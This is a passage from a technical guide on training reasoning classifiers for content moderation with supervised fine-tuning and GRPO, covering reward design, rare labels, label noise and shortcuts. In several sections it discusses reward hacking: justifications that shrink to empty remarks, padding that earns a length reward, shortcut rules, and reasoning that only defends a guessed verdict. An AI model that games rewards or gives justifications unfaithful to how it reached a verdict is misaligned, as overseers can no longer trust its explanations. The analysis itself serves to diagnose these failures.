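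The effect may be smaller for classifiers. Yu and colleagues chose these tasks because the reasoning scores were low, which left a lot of room for improvement, and both scores tend to rise with length anyway. Intermediate steps also matter more for a matrix puzzle than for a listing with two kittens and a price. Still, the experiment is easy to repeat. Moderation experts could write 64 justifications in a few days, and the team could leave the verdict out of the training target, as Yu and colleagues did with the answer.

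### Justifications written to fit a known label

A stronger model will get some cases wrong. The team can throw those cases out, but the remaining examples are mostly easy. Filtering by verdict also keeps answers like B, C and D from the kitten example, which are right for bad reasons or for none. The team can instead show the stronger model the correct label and ask it to explain that label.

A model that is given the label only has to find an argument for it, whereas a model without the label has to work out which verdict the facts support. Suppose a reviewer has mislabelled the kitten listing as "no violation". A model that reasons without the label will probably write something like A, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. If the model has been told "no violation", it may well write E, which argues that £40 is a contribution to costs. The classifier then learns that argument and will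 use it on the next private seller.

Even when the label is correct, a justification written to support it will tend to list the facts that favor the verdict and skip those that count against it. Where the facts give little support, the writer has an incentive to embellish. A classifier that imitates such texts has no label to start from for a new case, so it may learn to settle on a verdict early and then argue for it, which a consistency check would not catch.

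*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful and propagandistic memes, used GPT-4.1 to write the reasoning traces. The model received the meme, the annotation guidelines and the correct labels, with instructions to reason independently and not to copy the reference explanations. People then rated 200 traces from each of two datasets on how well they were grounded in the meme, and the average scores were 4.28 and 4.63 out of 5. Those are good scores, but they don't show whether the same observations could have supported the opposite label.

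Two of the reference explanations, which GPT-4o wrote to justify the labels, suggest that they sometimes could. Both cite humor, but in support of opposite labels. One Arabic meme uses wrestlers to joke about what private and public schools make parents buy. It is labeled "not propaganda", and the explanation cites humor, a lighthearted tone and cultural familiarity. In another, a young man in American-flag headgear tells his father that he is coming, and the father gives him a blessing. It is labeled "propaganda", and the explanation describes it as propaganda "through humor and cultural commentary".

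Two examples don't establish how common this is. Kmainasi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on traces written without the label, so their results don't measure any harm from including it. Until someone runs that comparison, it seems safer to let the stronger model reason without the label first and to have a person review cases where its answer and the label disagree. For the cases that remain, the team can request one justification for each possible label. A case is a poor training example if a reader finds the justifications equally convincing.

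### What reinforcement learning adds to different warm-ups

The meme study also helps compare first stages, because it follows several of them with the same reinforcement learning. It used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads both images and text, and two datasets. Hateful Memes is in English and has two labels and 8,500 training examples. ArMeme is in Arabic and has about 4,000 training examples and four labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. The last two labels each make up about 5% of the ArMeme data.

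Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned on labels with short explanations, then added detailed labels (such as the group under attack or the propaganda technique), and then the reasoning traces. The table reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. METEOR measures how closely an explanation's wording matches the reference, but not whether the explanation is grounded.

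| Training | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | METEOR | ArMeme, macro-F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| GRPO without SFT ("cold start") | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| SFT: labels and explanations | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| the same, then GRPO | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| SFT: detailed labels added | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| the same, then GRPO | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
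| SFT: reasoning traces added | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| the same, then GRPO | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| the same, then GRPO with thinking-length reward | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

On ArMeme, the three SFT models differ by up to 11 points before GRPO but by only about 2 points afterwards. The paper's running text gives 0.58 rather than 0.56 for the model with detailed labels, but this hardly affects the comparison. After GRPO, the model with the plainest supervised stage did about as well as the one trained on reasoning traces. For accuracy, having a supervised stage mattered much more than its content. The justifications may still differ in ways that METEOR doesn't detect.

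Skipping the supervised stage had very different effects on the two datasets. On Hateful Memes, GRPO alone matched basic SFT. On ArMeme, it reached an accuracy of 70.9%, close to the other models, but a macro-F1 of only 0.33, so it must have done badly on the rare labels, probably because the model hardly ever sampled them. If the model answers "other" 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts, the size used here, will include that answer. SFT doesn't depend on this sampling because it trains the model directly on examples of each rare label.

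The thinking-length reward is there to stop the model from emptying its reasoning section. For a reasoning trace of length L it is

R = 1 if L ≥ 150, and R = exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 · 50²)) if L < 150

A trace of length 100 gets 0.61, one of length 50 gets 0.14, and an empty one gets 0.01. Going beyond 150 earns no bonus. The trace-length term has a weight of 0.10 in the total reward, with 0.35 for the right label, 0.35 for the format, 0.12 for METEOR and 0.08 for the length of the explanation. Answers on ArMeme kept a stable length during training with this term, but got steadily shorter without it while the reward kept rising.

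The evidence that the length term also improves classification is weaker. Macro-F1 rose by one point on Hateful Memes and two on ArMeme, where accuracy fell slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the significance tests compare the final model with the SFT model, not with a model trained with GRPO but without that term. The term measures only length, so 150 words of padding would receive its full value.

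### A few hundred examples or tens of thousands

Liu and colleagues at Meta varied how much supervised data the model imitated, whereas the meme study varied what it imitated. They used three proprietary moderation tasks drawn from production data, called Task1, Task2 and Task3. In each, the model decides whether content or an account violates a policy, but they give very little detail about the policies. For this comparison they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, first on SFT sets of different sizes and then with reinforcement learning on a small set of high-quality examples (661 for Task1 and 200 for Task3).

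Reinforcement learning alone on these few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands. After SFT on thousands of examples, adding reinforcement learning typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points. After SFT on tens of thousands, the gain shrank and eventually levelled off.

This matters because good labels are slow and expensive to produce. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred cases to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

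The comparison probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning somewhat. Liu and colleagues sampled the RL examples in the same way as the test standard, but they don't say where the SFT labels came from. If the SFT labels were noisier, some of the difference is due to label quality rather than the training method. A team can check this by training with both methods on the same few hundred cases.

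There are two possible reasons why the gains shrink. Liu and colleagues argue that heavy SFT ties the model to the patterns it has learned, so it stops producing other lines of reasoning. The other possibility is that a model that already performs well has fewer errors left to correct. Comparing models after reinforcement learning shows whether the extra SFT did harm. It did if the heavily trained models perform worse than those given moderate SFT, but it was merely unnecessary if both perform equally well.

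The number of labels may explain the apparent conflict between Meta's results and those of the cold start on ArMeme. Meta's tasks have two possible verdicts, as does Hateful Memes, where the cold start also did reasonably well. A model choosing between two answers will usually sample both now and then, but with ArMeme's four labels, two of them rare, it may not sample them all. The supervised stage also affects more than accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning alone disregarded instructions more often, while those trained with SFT first misstated the policy more often.

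### Training on the policy, and a one-stage alternative

When labelled cases are scarce but the rules are detailed, a model can be trained on the rules first, as Mei and colleagues' meme classifier is with a policy manual. This suits a long policy that seldom changes. Rules that change every month are better left in the prompt, because a model that has memorized last month's exception may keep applying it.

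Guess-Think-Answer, a 2025 method for text classification, has no separate supervised stage. The model writes a provisional label, then its reasoning, then a final label. A supervised loss trains the guess and a reward trains the final answer and the format, so the model keeps learning from the correct label even when every sampled final answer is wrong. The order is a drawback for anyone who wants to rely on the reasoning, because the model guesses before giving any reasons, and the reasoning may only defend the guess. Teams using the method should record how often the final label differs from the guess and how often the change corrects an error.

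### Choosing a first stage

How much supervised training to do depends mostly on what the model already does before fine-tuning. A team can find out by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred labelled cases, at the temperature it plans to use in reinforcement learning.

1. If the model follows the format and samples every label at least occasionally, try reinforcement learning without SFT. It needs only a few hundred good labels and gives a baseline for everything else.
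2. If some labels hardly ever appear, fine-tune on labelled cases until they do, with extra examples of the rare ones. If the reasoning is left empty at this stage, the later prompt should include a worked justification, and the reward should require one.
3. If the verdicts are reasonable but the justifications are thin or ungrounded, add between 50 and 500 justifications from experts or from a stronger model that has not seen the label. Check them against the input before training.
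4. Use justifications written to a known label only where the stronger model fails without it, and have a person read them.
5. If the model misunderstands the rules even with the policy in the prompt, and the rules are stable, train on the policy text.

The best labels should go to reinforcement learning and the test set, not to SFT. A model is most certain about cases it was trained on in SFT, so reusing them for reinforcement learning, as in the radiology study, may produce groups in which all answers agree.

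To find out when to stop, the team should save the model at several points, for example after 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 examples, and repeat the eight-answer test each time on cases outside the SFT data. If a model gets a case right with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong verdicts with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for p = 0.5, 57% for p = 0.9 or 0.1, and 8% for p = 0.99 or 0.01. Fewer mixed groups are therefore expected as the model improves, and the count is only informative when split up:

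- More groups that are entirely right means that SFT is working, and that there is less left for reinforcement learning to do.
- More groups that are entirely wrong means that the model is becoming certain of its mistakes, which GRPO then can't correct. This is the clearest sign that SFT has gone too far.
- Eight nearly identical justifications are a warning even if the verdicts still vary, since there is little choice of reasoning to reinforce.

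Liu and colleagues suggest another measure, pass@N minus pass@1, where pass@N is the probability that at least one of N answers is right. They describe it as a loose upper limit on what reinforcement learning can add after SFT. It is very loose on a yes-or-no task, where guessing by coin flip would give a pass@8 of 99.6%. Running a short trial of reinforcement learning from two or three of the saved models and choosing between them by their results afterwards is more reliable, because the model with the highest accuracy after SFT may have the least left to gain.

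## Rewarding the correct verdict

An exact-match reward, 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, needs no judge model and takes almost no compute. But a model choosing between only two or three labels often gives the same verdict in every rollout of a group. The rewards are then all equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from that group. Rare labels and mislabeled examples also cause problems.

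Changing the two reward values doesn't help. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses +1 and −1, but GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with 1 and 0. The choice of training inputs, the number of rollouts and the label weights do make a difference.

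### Groups without a signal

The share of uniform groups, with all G verdicts right or all wrong, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance of a right verdict:

| Chance of a right verdict | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically none |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

Real data are worse than this, because a model with 90% accuracy doesn't have a 90% chance on every input. It gets most of them right every time and some of them wrong every time. Zhou and colleagues measured this on three tasks. In ContractNLI the model decides whether a non-disclosure agreement supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. In ICLR Review it reads a paper's reviews and predicts whether the conference accepted it, and in MIMIC it reads a hospital discharge summary and predicts whether the patient will be readmitted. The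 model, Qwen3-4B, had already learned to imitate reasoning from GPT-4.1-mini. It then answered every training input eight times:

| Task | All eight right | Mixed | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 75.8% | 18.8% | 5.3% |
| ICLR Review | 69.5% | 21.9% | 8.6% |
| MIMIC | 57.0% | 28.5% | 14.6% |

The first row implies that the average accuracy on ContractNLI was at most about 92%. If all the inputs had been equally hard, at least 47% of the groups would have been mixed, but only 19% were. Part of the reason is that the supervised stage had used the same inputs, except those that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong four times in a row. On these left-out inputs, between 34% and 49% of the groups were mixed.

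A format reward can make a group look mixed when its verdicts are all the same. Suppose all eight verdicts are right but one answer has a tag in the wrong place. However small the penalty, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so the group's update trains only tag placement. A team should therefore count mixed groups by the verdict alone. Zhou and colleagues do this by discarding groups with uniform verdicts before they add a judge's score to the reward.

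Mixed groups have a weakness of their own when there are few labels. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the chance of a right answer into two parts:

p = pᵣ + (1 − pᵣ) · p_g

Here pᵣ is the probability that the model reaches the right answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability that it gets there some other way, for example by guessing. In open-ended mathematics p_g is close to zero, but on a yes-or-no task it can easily be one half. A model that reasons its way to the right verdict 20% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its right verdicts are lucky guesses. GRPO reinforces the lucky verdicts as much as the reasoned ones. It also gives right answers a larger advantage when they are rarer in their group. A single right answer among 16 gets +3.87, while each right answer in an evenly split group gets +1. If the model's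 reasoning about an input leads to the wrong verdict 15 times out of 16, the one right verdict may well be a slip, like answer D in the kitten example.

### Rare labels

If 1% of the marketplace's listings break the rules, a model that always answers "no violation" is right 99% of the time. Once a model does this, the exact-match reward can't correct it, because all its rollouts on a given listing get the same reward and every advantage is zero. The trainer therefore has to prevent the model from reaching this state.

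Zhou and colleagues do this with a variant they call Balanced Dynamic GRPO (BD-GRPO), which fills each training batch as follows.

1. Divide the places in the batch equally among the labels. A batch of 16 inputs with two labels has eight places for each.
2. For each label, draw six times as many inputs as there are places, and sample eight rollouts for each input.
3. Discard the inputs on which all eight rollouts earned the same reward, and fill the places with the first inputs that remain.
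4. If too few remain, fill the empty places with random inputs that have the same label.

Balancing without filtering isn't enough, because one label may have many more uniform groups than the other. The batch then looks balanced while most of the signal comes from one label. Zhou and colleagues report that the model swung back and forth, predicting first one label too often and then another. They also trained versions without each of the two parts. The scores are macro-F1:

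| Training | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| BD-GRPO | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| BD-GRPO without balancing | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| BD-GRPO without filtering | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |
| Share of the rarest label | 11% | 37% | 22% |

Without balancing, the MIMIC model was worse after reinforcement learning than before. It predicted readmission for 6% of patients, when the true rate was 22%. An automatic score for how well the evidence supports the explanations still rose from 0.057 to 0.080, because predictions of "not readmitted" are easier to support, so choosing a model by that score alone would have favored the worse one.

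ContractNLI has an even rarer label, yet the version without balancing did slightly better on it, so label shares alone don't predict a collapse. A plausible explanation is that contracts usually contain enough information to settle the question, whereas discharge summaries leave a lot open, and a model that can't tell the cases apart loses little by giving the common answer.

Filtering raises accuracy by only 0.007 to 0.010, based on one training run per version, and the unfiltered runs also used a slightly tighter clipping limit. The reduction in training time is much clearer. On four H100 processors, BD-GRPO took between 1.6 and 3.9 hours, compared with 6.4 to 7.7 hours without filtering, even though it samples far more rollouts per step. Sampling many inputs and training only on the few useful ones is faster because rollouts can run in parallel, unlike training steps.

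A model trained on balanced batches, where violations are as common as clean listings, may flag too many listings in real traffic. Precision should therefore be measured at the natural rate of violations.

### Partial credit and the shortcuts it opens

A classifier's verdict can be a set of marked passages instead of a single label. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark every passage in a generated text that its source does not support. The reward is the F1 score between the characters the model marked and those human annotators marked. If neither marked anything, the reward is 1.

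This gives partial credit for a passage that is slightly too long or too short, which makes uniform groups rarer. It also makes one answer much easier than the others. On a clean text, an empty list earns the full reward. On a text with a hallucination, the model has to find the right passage, and it often gets little or nothing for trying. Here is an invented example with eight rollouts on each kind of text:

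| Rollouts | Clean text: reward | Advantage | Text with a hallucination: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that mark nothing | 1 each | +1 each | 0 each | −0.51 each |
| Four that mark something | 0 each | −1 each | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 | +2.46, +0.60, −0.51, −0.51 |

If the two kinds of text are equally common, marking nothing has an average advantage of +0.24, so the model learns to mark less even though half of the texts contain a hallucination. Su and colleagues found the same bias in the advantages of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B on all three tasks. During GRPO training, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

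The obvious remedy is to lower the reward for a correct empty list, say from 1 to 0.5. Under GRPO this has no effect, since dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages on the clean text back to +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore scale the advantage after that division, and only for clean texts:

A = α · (r − mean) / std, with α = 0.5

In the invented example, marking nothing now gets +0.5 on the clean text and −0.51 on the other, so the bias almost disappears. Su and colleagues call this Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) and chose 0.5 by trying values on validation data. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division altogether, so that lowering the reward for a correct empty list by a factor γ does have an effect. These are averages over summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data:

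| Training of the 7B model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without reasoning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, γ = 1.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| Dr. GRPO, γ = 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, γ = 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

CAPO raised recall by about four points and lowered precision by two. Most of its gain in F1 came from the structured-data task, where the score rose from 56.3 to 60.4. On summaries it was no better than plain GRPO. Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling the reward can't solve the problem and describe the Dr. GRPO variants as inferior to standard GRPO, but in their own results γ = 0.5 scores slightly higher than standard GRPO. Both remedies seem to work somewhat if the factor is well chosen.

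A moderation model can develop the same bias if it has to name the clause that a listing breaks, because "no violation" is a single fixed answer, while there are many wrong ways to report a violation.

Inputs with several labels raise a similar question. The radiology study by Wei and colleagues rewarded the average of precision and recall over the findings that the model listed. Suppose a report documents three of the 13 possible findings. Three imperfect answers would earn these rewards:

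| Answer | Exact match | Average of precision and recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three findings and one wrong one | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only the most obvious finding | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| All 13 findings | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Exact match doesn't separate these answers. The average barely separates them, and a model can get the same reward for naming only the one finding it predicts with confidence as for attempting all three. F1 ranks the answers more sensibly. There seem to be no published comparisons of these rewards on reasoning classifiers, so a team that uses the average should track how many labels the model lists per input during training. The team also needs a rule for inputs with no findings, where recall is undefined, and an all-or-nothing rule would bring back the bias toward empty lists.

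### Rollouts per input and batch size

Liu and colleagues at Meta varied the number of rollouts per input on two of their moderation tasks:

| Rollouts per input | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

They don't name the measure, but it is presumably recall at 90% precision, which they use in the next experiment. On Task1, going from 8 rollouts to 64 turned a nearly useless classifier into a usable one. On Task2, most of the gain came by 32 rollouts. More rollouts turn some uniform groups into mixed ones and give a steadier estimate of the group's average. The drop on Task1 from 0.65 to 0.55 could be noise, since recall at a fixed precision depends on a handful of cases near the threshold and the table has no confidence intervals.

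The effective batch size had an even larger effect on Task1:

| Effective batch size | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 |

The effective batch size is the number of samples per processor, times the number of processors, times the number of passes before each update. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 1,024, but they don't say whether a "sample" is an input or a rollout. If it is a rollout, raising the number of rollouts per input from 8 to 64 with the same inputs also makes the batch eight times larger, so the two tables partly show the same effect. The lowest values, 0.17 and 0.18, would fit that interpretation. A team with limited hardware could test this by holding the total number of rollouts constant and comparing, say, 128 inputs with 8 rollouts each to 16 inputs with 64 each.

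Longer training also improved performance, which rose sharply at about 2.4 billion training tokens and levelled off from 4.8 billion. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, used batches of only 128 answers (8 rollouts for each of 16 inputs) and still improved performance on two of three tasks. Their filter kept most of the uniform groups out of those batches, which may be why such small batches were enough. No one has compared the two approaches on the same task.

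### Training only where the samples disagree

Filtering the data once, before training, takes less compute and can also avoid uniform groups. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each of 677 Task1 examples six times, twice at each of three sampling temperatures. They called an example easy if all six verdicts were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement example if the verdicts differed. Then they ran GRPO on different subsets.

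| Training examples | Number | F1 (interval) | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.89) | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.87) | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.89) | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked as well as training on the full set, which was more than ten times as large. Training on almost ten times as many easy examples worked clearly worse. The model still learned something from them, which isn't surprising, because a model that is right 90% of the time gets six out of six in about half of all attempts.

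The paper's example counts don't add up. It lists 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples, a total of 703. But the figure of 601 comes from removing the 76 hard examples from 677, so either the easy or the disagreement count must be 26 too high. If the disagreement count is wrong, the best result came from only 35 examples. The general finding would still hold, but the claimed hundredfold reduction in data compared with SFT shouldn't be taken as precise. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model has an F1 of only 0.49 on the same task with a reward for accuracy and format. The test conditions must therefore have differed, so the 0.88 is comparable only with the other rows of this table.

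In the table, F1 was 0.87 with the hard examples and 0.86 without them, and the intervals overlap. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' further claim that removing the hard examples consistently improves performance.

The method's most useful feature may be that disagreement can be measured without labels. The marketplace could run its model six times over 10,000 unlabelled listings and send experts only those on which the verdicts differ. This filter would miss listings that the model gets wrong every time, so the experts should also see a random sample. A filter applied once also goes out of date, because the model soon becomes consistent on a few dozen examples. BD-GRPO avoids this by checking again at every step, but needs many more rollouts.

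### Wrong labels

There is little evidence on how wrong training labels affect reasoning classifiers. Liu and colleagues suggest that their hard examples produced noisy rewards, but they don't report checking the labels. Jungo and Fischer, who trained a model to sort scanned documents into 16 types, found test cases where the reasoning and verdict both made sense and the label was wrong. Because the document types overlap, the training data probably contains such errors too. No one seems to have run a controlled experiment yet by flipping a known share of the labels and then training a reasoning classifier with GRPO.

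Suppose a reviewer has labelled the kitten listing "no violation" by mistake. If all the model's rollouts say "violation", they all earn 0, every advantage is zero and the wrong label does no harm. In SFT, by contrast, the loss is largest when the model gives the target a low probability. The wrong label can do harm in GRPO when the rollouts disagree. If 15 out of 16 say "violation" and one says "no violation", that one gets an advantage of +3.87, and training makes whatever argument it used more likely.

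Filtering for mixed groups therefore removes some mislabelled cases and concentrates others. In the ICLR data, the inputs that GPT-4.1-mini had failed on made up 15% of the training set but 30% of the mixed groups. Wrong labels are probably more common among these inputs. Before training, someone should reread every case on which all samples contradict the label. At Meta this would have been 76 examples, which an expert could reread in a few hours.

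### New ability or better choices

Accuracy can rise because the model has learned to solve new cases, or because it answers correctly more often on cases it could already sometimes solve. Liu and colleagues tested this on Task2 by comparing pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is right, with maj@N, the chance that at least half are right. When N is 1, both equal accuracy.

| Model | maj@1 | maj@32 |
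|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The trained model was much more consistent, and its majority score came closer to the SFT model's pass@N. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly selects among answers the model could already give. One answer from the trained model was better than a vote among 32 answers from the SFT model, and took a small fraction of the compute.

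For a yes-or-no task, though, the majority score is more informative than pass@N. If training had only made the model repeat its usual verdict more reliably, accuracy would have stopped at about 0.77, the level the SFT model reaches by voting. Instead, accuracy rose to 0.82 and the majority score to 0.83. The model's majority verdict therefore changed from wrong to right on a net total of roughly 6% of cases. This means the model learned something about where the policy's boundary lies, even if it could already produce both verdicts before this training.

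Su and colleagues found a similar pattern before training. Reasoning didn't improve the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on hallucinated passages when the model gave one answer, but it did when they took the best of several, and the improvement grew with the number of answers. The model was therefore already producing some good answers that training could reinforce, although picking the best of many also favors any method that produces more varied output.

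What the model learns may also be specific to the training cases. On the ICLR reviews, the share of right verdicts on inputs that GPT-4.1-mini had failed on rose from about 8% to 23% during training, with little loss of accuracy on the others. If this had carried over fully to new papers, test accuracy should have risen by about two points. Macro-F1 rose by 0.004, which isn't statistically significant, but 655 test papers aren't quite enough to rule out a two-point gain.

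Jungo and Fischer's results are more encouraging. They trained on ten of the 16 document types and tested on the other six, listing only those six in the prompt. The model trained with an exact-match and format reward got 78.7% right, and the one trained with SFT got 43.2%. The SFT model often ignored the list and answered with a type it had seen in training. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised accuracy only to 48.4%. All three models were almost equally accurate on the familiar types, so a platform that expects to add new categories should test its classifier on a category left out of training.

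## What a verdict-only reward does to the reasoning

An exact-match reward gives answers A, B, C and D in the kitten example the same credit. It still favors sound arguments to some extent, even if nobody reads them, because a sound argument usually ends in the right verdict and a muddled one often doesn't. Justifications therefore need not get worse as verdicts get better. The size of this effect depends on the task, and for classifiers it can be very small.

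### A theorem in favor of the reward

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this idea into a theorem about GRPO. They count reasoning as correct, or sound, if it is logically accurate and complete. For a single input, let s be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β and that the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

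With a reward of 1 or 0, the mean and standard deviation of such a group come close to

μ = sα + (1 − s)β and σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

Subtracting the mean from α and from β, and dividing by σ, gives the average advantages:

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

gap between them: (α − β) / σ

As long as α exceeds β, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one, so each update makes sound reasoning more likely.

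That gives the direction of the pressure, but its strength depends on the size of the gap. The next table shows the strength in three cases, using numbers invented for illustration. In each case, α is 0.95 and half of the rollouts are sound.

| Task | β | μ | σ | Gap | Right verdicts with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answer | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.499 | 1.70 | 10% |
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.447 | 1.01 | 34% |
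| One class dominates | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.263 | 0.19 | 49% |

The first two rows differ only in how easy it is to guess right. The last row describes a clean listing on a marketplace where most listings are clean, so a model that reasons badly defaults to "no violation" and is usually right. The pressure to reason well is about a ninth as strong there as in the first row. Having few labels weakens this pressure but doesn't reverse it.

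The last row applies only to inputs with the common label. On a listing that breaks the rules, the same lazy habit leads to the wrong verdict nine times out of ten, so β is 0.10 and the gap returns to 1.70. In theory, the balanced batches from the previous section should therefore improve the reasoning as well as protect the rare label.

Wen and colleagues drew their evidence from competition mathematics. Other researchers had found that the original model often catches up with its trained version when both get many attempts per problem, which suggested that training adds no new reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was sound as well as the answer. By that count, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the original on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The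 difference was small on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems. A small model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its decisions on the hardest problems by hand.

They also repeated the training run themselves and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, however, nearly all the answers to the easier training questions were right, but a substantial fraction still contained flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is right, GRPO has no signal to correct such flaws. A classifier that starts reinforcement learning with 90% accuracy already gets nearly every answer in a group right on most inputs.

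### The same reward with and without shortcuts

If a crude rule gives the right answer almost as often as proper reasoning does, β is close to α, and the theorem implies that the reward should do little to improve the reasoning. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a test of this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They used theory-of-mind questions, which ask what the people in a story know, want or believe, and rewarded only the right answer and the right format.

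Several popular datasets of this kind contain shortcuts. Hi-ToM, for example, has questions like "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" For 95% of the questions, the correct answer is wherever the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene.

On two datasets without obvious shortcuts, OpenToM and ToMATO, the reasoning improved. Two judge models rated its logical consistency out of 10, and the average rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM and from 5.4 to 8.8 on ToMATO. The judges may have given higher scores to reasoning that led to a right answer, which happened much more often after training. But when Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning without its final answer, the untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, so the reasoning contained useful steps or at least pointed clearly to the answer.

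Training on ExploreToM, a dataset with shortcuts, had a very different effect. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, yet the judges rated its reasoning lower than that of the untrained model. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM, which it had not trained on, fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, so it is an imperfect test of reasoning, but the drop shows that what the model had learned was of little use elsewhere.

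These results also show that having few possible labels doesn't have to be a problem. Some OpenToM questions ask whether a character's attitude is positive, neutral or negative. The 7B model got 36% of these right before training, which is close to chance. It reached 76% after training with written reasoning, but stayed at 36% after training with the same kind of reward and no written reasoning. A reward for the verdict encourages a model to work through the story when it can't find the verdict otherwise.

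A platform can check its own data for shortcuts in much the same way as Zhong and colleagues did:

1. Show a language model a small, varied sample of labelled cases and ask it to propose simple rules that might predict the label.
2. Turn each rule into a few lines of code and run it on other cases.
3. Treat the rule as a shortcut if it beats the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant.
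4. Repeat the search three times.

They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predict which option is correct. For moderation data, the threshold in step 3 needs a test set with equal numbers of each label. If 90% of the listings are clean, always answering "clean" is 90% accurate, so no rule can beat it by 20 points.

### Shorter justifications and fewer visible errors

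In content moderation, the justifications may disappear. When Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded only the final label, performance soon stopped improving, and the justifications shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became brief or empty remarks followed by "true" or "false", much like answer C in the kitten example.

The formula for the gap can also help explain this length collapse. Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short reasoning, instead of sound and unsound reasoning, to explain why the answers of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's model trained without SFT, grew longer during training. On hard mathematics problems, long reasoning is right more often, so the reward favors length. On a moderation task, a model may recognize most violations without much reasoning, and a long justification then mainly adds chances to make a mistake. Suppose short answers are right 90% of the time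 and long ones 88%. If half the rollouts are long, the average advantage of long answers is 0.06 lower than that of short ones. That difference is tiny, but it could push the model toward short answers on thousands of inputs.

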